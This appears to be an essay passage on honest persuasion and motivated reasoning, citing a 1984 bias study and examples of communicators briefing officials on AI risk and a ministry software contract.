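Ruth can raise the same point more usefully by asking Margaret whether she would trust the panel's method if it had given a median of 2030. Ruth ought to ask herself, too, whether she would still distrust the method in that case. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death-penalty experiment in which each side had found fault with the study it disliked. Telling people to be fair and unbiased made no difference, but asking them whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result removed most of the bias.

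Shading the message is more tempting, because it often feels like tact. A speaker always has to choose what to emphasise, and opening with a software contract is not dishonest. Emphasis becomes dishonest when the listener would feel misled on learning what the speaker really thinks. A campaigner who tells trade unions that AI will take most jobs and tells executives that it will just help their staff is being dishonest, even if she can defend each sentence. Akash's choice is harder to judge. He never hid the risk of losing control of AI from staffers, but he listed it among other dangers, so some may have left without realising how much it worried people in his field.

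leticiagarcia takes a firm view on this. Someone who believes that humanity faces extinction, she argues, does nobody a favour by concealing it. Her experience with the word "extinction" suggests that communicators can overestimate what honesty will lose them. It is one case, though, and we only know about the parliamentarians who stayed to listen. A practical check is for the speaker to imagine all her audiences reading all her briefings. If that would embarrass her, she should change one of them.

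A communicator who looks for an audience's stakes may start dismissing its arguments without considering them. Parliamentarians sometimes told leticiagarcia that the heads of AI companies exaggerate the danger to attract investment. She called this a fair concern but gave reasons against it, including that Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares. When another parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from developing anything too dangerous, leticiagarcia asked whether boards always prevent harm. In both cases she learned what the person believed and could respond to it, which she could not have done if she had dismissed the objection as denial.

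García Martínez's rule for dealing with criticism is riskier. She requires much more evidence to change a message she cares deeply about than to change a minor one. This served her well when staffers wrongly predicted that nobody would sign. The rule is sensible for principles, but applying it to forecasts would produce the same bias as in the saliva test, where people waited longer for the result they wanted.

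Margaret may have an objection that Ruth hasn't thought of. The supplier may, for example, have already agreed to replace the software with better AI as it becomes available, at no extra charge, and to reduce its price if the ministry needs fewer caseworkers. In that case, the break clause would save far less than £200 million, and Ruth should withdraw her request.
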